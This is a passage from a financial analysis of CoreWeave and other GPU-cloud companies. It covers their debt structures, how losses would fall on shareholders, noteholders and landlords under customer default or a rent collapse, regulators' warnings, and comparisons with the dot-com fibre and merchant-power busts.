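After CoreWeave's third-quarter results, Greg Miller, an analyst at the bank Citizens, had the highest price target, $180 a share. The optimistic case depends on margins continuing to rise as new sites start to bring in revenue. Margins have risen this way since the first quarter of 2026, when the adjusted operating margin was about 1%. Management expects revenue to reach an annual rate of $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2026, up from $14.6 billion in the third quarter.

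The most valuable part of the case comes in 2027, when customers must renew their contracts or give up more than 130,000 chips. Sirois reports management's view that the renewals could add almost $4 billion of yearly revenue without new equipment. Nearly all of that would be profit, enough to cover most of an interest bill that is rising toward about $4.4 billion a year. Three years of this extra income would be worth about $10 billion today at a 10% discount rate, or $18 a share before tax.

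However, $4 billion spread over 130,000 chips means charging customers about $3.70 more per GPU-hour than they pay now. Short-term H200 rents were high enough to cover that in late November, but SpaceX's offer for early 2027 is lower, and H100s rent for much less.

Dilution also makes $180 harder to reach. If the share price rose above about $108, all the convertible notes and warrants described earlier would turn into shares. Together with the other new shares, they would add about 180 million to the original 558 million. At $180 each, the shares would then have to be worth $133 billion in total instead of $100 billion. But the warrant holders would pay the company $4.75 billion, the converted notes would no longer be debt, and the capped calls would offset part of the dilution.

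### The case against

Sirois quotes a CNBC guest who argued that the rising cost of capital uses up each extra dollar of revenue. CoreWeave's third-quarter accounts nearly support this. The company kept about 23 cents of each extra dollar of revenue before interest, but a $206 million rise in its interest bill left only 4 cents.

Management forecasts a better fourth quarter, with adjusted operating income up about $420 million and interest up about $250 million at the midpoints. Operating income would still cover less than three quarters of the interest, so the optimistic case depends on much higher rents on old chips or cheaper debt.

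Bajarin argues that a strong contract can make the business safer without leaving much for its shareholders. The lenders, the landlord and a customer with bargaining power all agree their terms before the shareholders receive anything. Bajarin also distinguishes customers who add capacity during a shortage from customers who renew once they have other choices. Almost all the evidence so far concerns the first group.

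CoreWeave's shares jumped 25% on its third-quarter results, but HSBC stayed sceptical, according to wallstreetONLINE's *CoreWeave explodiert um 25 Prozent* (2026). The shares lost the whole gain within two weeks. Investors are also suing CoreWeave in a class action that accuses it of hiding construction delays.

Margins are rising, and the company has raised money in a bad market. But the shares pay off well only if rents for old chips stay high for several years, and prices for new contracts were already falling in November.

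### When a large customer stops paying

If the laboratory stops paying for the example cluster after two years, the neocloud has to rent the cluster to someone else at $1.80 an hour. The subsidiary that holds the contract then has $4,980 a year per chip left after running costs, but it owes its lenders $10,230.

Shareholders lose first, because the parent stops receiving $3,070 a year. Any cash reserve in the subsidiary covers the lenders' shortfall of $5,250 per chip for a while. After that, the outcome depends on whether the parent has guaranteed the loan.

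If the parent has given a guarantee, it must pay the $5,250 per chip each year. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave are worth roughly $4.5 billion a year, enough to rent about 190,000 chips on the example's terms. A default of that size would cost the parent about $1 billion a year in guarantee payments alone. That money would come from the funds that pay interest on the parent's notes, so the noteholders would be the next to suffer.

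If the loan is non-recourse, the parent can give up the subsidiary without repaying the debt. Burch and Margulies explain that the lenders and investors can then take control of the subsidiary and collect its income. In the example, they are still owed $27,350 per chip. Rent of $1.80 an hour, discounted at 6%, would recover about half of that in three more years and about three quarters in five.

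Cape Fear Advisors report that CoreWeave had $5.3 billion of non-recourse debt at the end of September, about a ninth of its total debt. The December loan will add up to $4.3 billion and, contrary to an earlier press report, stays on CoreWeave's balance sheet. Both non-recourse loans depend on Meta, which is very unlikely to default. CoreWeave has therefore protected itself against a default by Meta but still bears much of the risk that weaker customers will default.

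The landlord would probably keep receiving its rent, because chips earn nothing without a building and power. Whoever controls the chips can afford the rent as long as customers pay more than $1.20 an hour.

Nvidia has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, which would help CoreWeave, but the commitment averages only about $900 million a year. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI would not help CoreWeave because it covers a different site.

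### When contracts end during a slump

If customers pay in full for five years and rents then collapse, the losses usually fall on people other than the subsidiary's lenders, because the subsidiary has repaid its contract-backed loan by then. Those lenders can still lose money if their loan outlasts the contract, as CoreWeave's August 2026 loan may.

| New rent per GPU-hour | Yearly cash per chip after running costs | Who goes short |
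|---|---|---|
| $2.27 | $8,890 | Nobody, because the owner still earns 10% on the whole cluster |
| $1.50 | $2,480 | Shareholders, then noteholders if the company can't replace its notes |
| $1.20 | about zero | Noteholders, who get nothing from these chips |
| $0.72 | −$4,000 | The landlord, unless the company pays the rent from other income |

At $1.50 an hour, the parent receives only a fifth less per chip than it did while the loan was running, because it no longer has loan payments to make. CoreWeave could carry on for some time if it had no other debts, but it has at least $5.35 billion of notes due in 2031, when the contracts on about 500,000 chips from 2026 are likely to end. At $1.50 an hour, those chips would produce about $1.2 billion a year.

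CoreWeave would then have to sell new notes or shares to investors who had just watched rents fall. If it couldn't, it would default. Noteholders have a claim on the parent, which owns the old chips and whatever remains in newer subsidiaries after their lenders are paid. Two years of rent from the old chips at $1.50 would be worth about $2.2 billion at a 10% discount rate. At the end of September 2026, CoreWeave owed $29.3 billion on notes, supplier credit and other parent-level debt.

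Landlords would lose money next if the company gave up its leases in bankruptcy, since the law limits their claim to a small part of the remaining rent. Lenders to newer clusters would still have the customer contracts, but customers can leave if their clusters aren't run properly, so these lenders would probably prefer to keep the company operating.

Nvidia would be much more exposed in this case than in the first, because many neoclouds would need its rental floors at once.

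### What central banks and the IMF have warned about

A neocloud's failure would be small compared with the financial system. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers' bond sales to more than double to over $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). CoreWeave's debt is about 15% of that amount. In April, the International Monetary Fund considered the risk from hyperscalers' debt contained because these companies produce so much cash. It found that the balance sheets of data-centre and GPU-cloud operators were more sensitive to the cost of rapid expansion.

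Officials worry more about the links between companies. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 circular deals since 2023, in which AI companies received about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt and promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. If one of these companies got into trouble, the others would lose expected revenue and the debt behind the deals would lose value. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend limiting banks' exposure to AI and requiring banks to hold more capital against it.

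The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned in June that companies disclose little about these deals and that the same asset could be pledged as security for several loans, as Fortune (2026) reported. CoreWeave's separate subsidiaries should make double pledging harder, because each group of lenders can check which chips its borrower owns. The bank was also concerned that if hyperscalers cut their spending, contractors, chip makers, AI laboratories and private lenders would all lose revenue at once, and this risk applies fully to neoclouds.

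In November, the European Central Bank compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). For neoclouds, the closest precedents are the fibre networks of the dot-com period and the gas-fired power stations that followed.

### Long-distance fibre, around 2001

In the late 1990s, Global Crossing, Level 3, Williams Communications and others laid fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. Many of their investors believed that internet traffic was doubling every few months, but it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also learned to send many colours of light through one strand, so each cable could carry far more than its builders planned. By common estimates, less than 5% of the long-distance fibre was in use when the boom ended.

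The carriers' contracts often ran for about 20 years and were paid in advance. But the carriers sold much of the capacity to one another, so when prices collapsed, buyers and sellers failed together. In some cases, two carriers swapped similar capacity and both reported revenue.

Telephone equipment makers had lent their customers money, much as Nvidia now guarantees its customers' debts. Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised to lend about $8 billion. In 2001 it refused to lend more to Winstar, a young wireless network company, which went bankrupt within weeks.

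Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12.4 billion of debt. Under a rescue plan that August, new investors would pay $250 million for 61.5% of the company, and creditors would get the remaining shares, $300 million in cash and $200 million of new notes. With the shares valued at the price the investors would pay, the creditors' package was worth about 5 cents per dollar of debt. The old shareholders got nothing. WorldCom's bondholders recovered about 36 cents per dollar, partly because millions of telephone customers still paid their bills.

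The cables remained useful, and their cheap capacity helped video streaming and cloud computing grow. Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion, including debt. In 2024 Lumen, which now owns Level 3, signed about $8.5 billion of contracts to connect data centres for AI, partly on routes from the first boom.

### Merchant power stations, around 2002–03

American companies added roughly 200 gigawatts of gas-fired power stations in the first half of the 2000s, equal to about a quarter of the country's total generating capacity in 2000. Many were merchant plants, which sell at market prices and have no captive customers. Supply grew faster than demand, and the gap between the price of electricity and the cost of the gas used to make it shrank.

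Some power plants had contracts much like take-or-pay, in which an energy trader paid the plant's owner a fixed fee for the right to turn the trader's own gas into electricity there. After Enron, the largest trader, collapsed in December 2001, lenders lost confidence in the other traders, and several of those traders paid to get out of their contracts.

California was a much better debtor, but it still didn't pay the full price. During the 2001 electricity shortage, the state signed about $43 billion of long-term power contracts. When prices fell, it renegotiated many of them for lower prices or shorter terms. Hyperscalers could put similar pressure on a neocloud that needs their next contract.

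NRG Energy and Mirant went bankrupt in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005. The utility company TECO Energy handed two large plants to its lenders rather than keep paying for them. In 2004 Duke Energy sold eight plants in the south-east for $475 million, or about $89 per kilowatt. That was probably around a fifth of what they had cost to build.

Creditors who could wait did much better. When Calpine left bankruptcy in 2008, its unsecured creditors received most of the new company's shares and recovered most of what they were owed, while its old shareholders received only warrants. Cheap shale gas later led the plants to run more. In January 2025 Constellation, a large power company, agreed to buy Calpine for $16.4 billion plus its debts, partly because data centres need so much electricity.

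### Where the comparison fails

A chip loses value even when it is switched off, so a lender that seizes chips in a slump has to rent them out immediately, which adds to the surplus that caused the slump. By contrast, a lender that took over a gas turbine in 2003 could leave it almost idle for five years and still own a good turbine, and fibre lasts for decades.

The long-lived parts of a neocloud's business are the building and the grid connection, which are the equivalent of the fibre. Whoever holds them after a crash could profit from the next wave of demand. For most neoclouds, the landlord holds them. IREN owns its sites, so its shareholders would have a better chance of a late recovery than CoreWeave's, provided that IREN's lenders didn't take the sites first.

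Chips' short lives also help end a glut. If owners stopped buying, the surplus would become obsolete within a few years, whereas much of the spare fibre lay unused for a decade. That would help buyers of the next generation of chips, but it would come too late for shareholders who had paid for this one.

Neoclouds also start from a stronger position than the carriers did. Microsoft and Meta can pay for what they ordered, which few of Global Crossing's customers could, and the equipment is in use. In June 2026, Burch and Margulies found that the supply of second-hand GPUs had dried up because owners earned more by keeping them, and that a new B300 was easier to buy than a used H100.

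They still expect neoclouds to consolidate as airlines and telephone companies did, and they think newcomers have three to five years to grow, sell themselves or fail. In the telecom bust, Level 3's shareholders lost most of their money too, although the company survived and bought its rivals.
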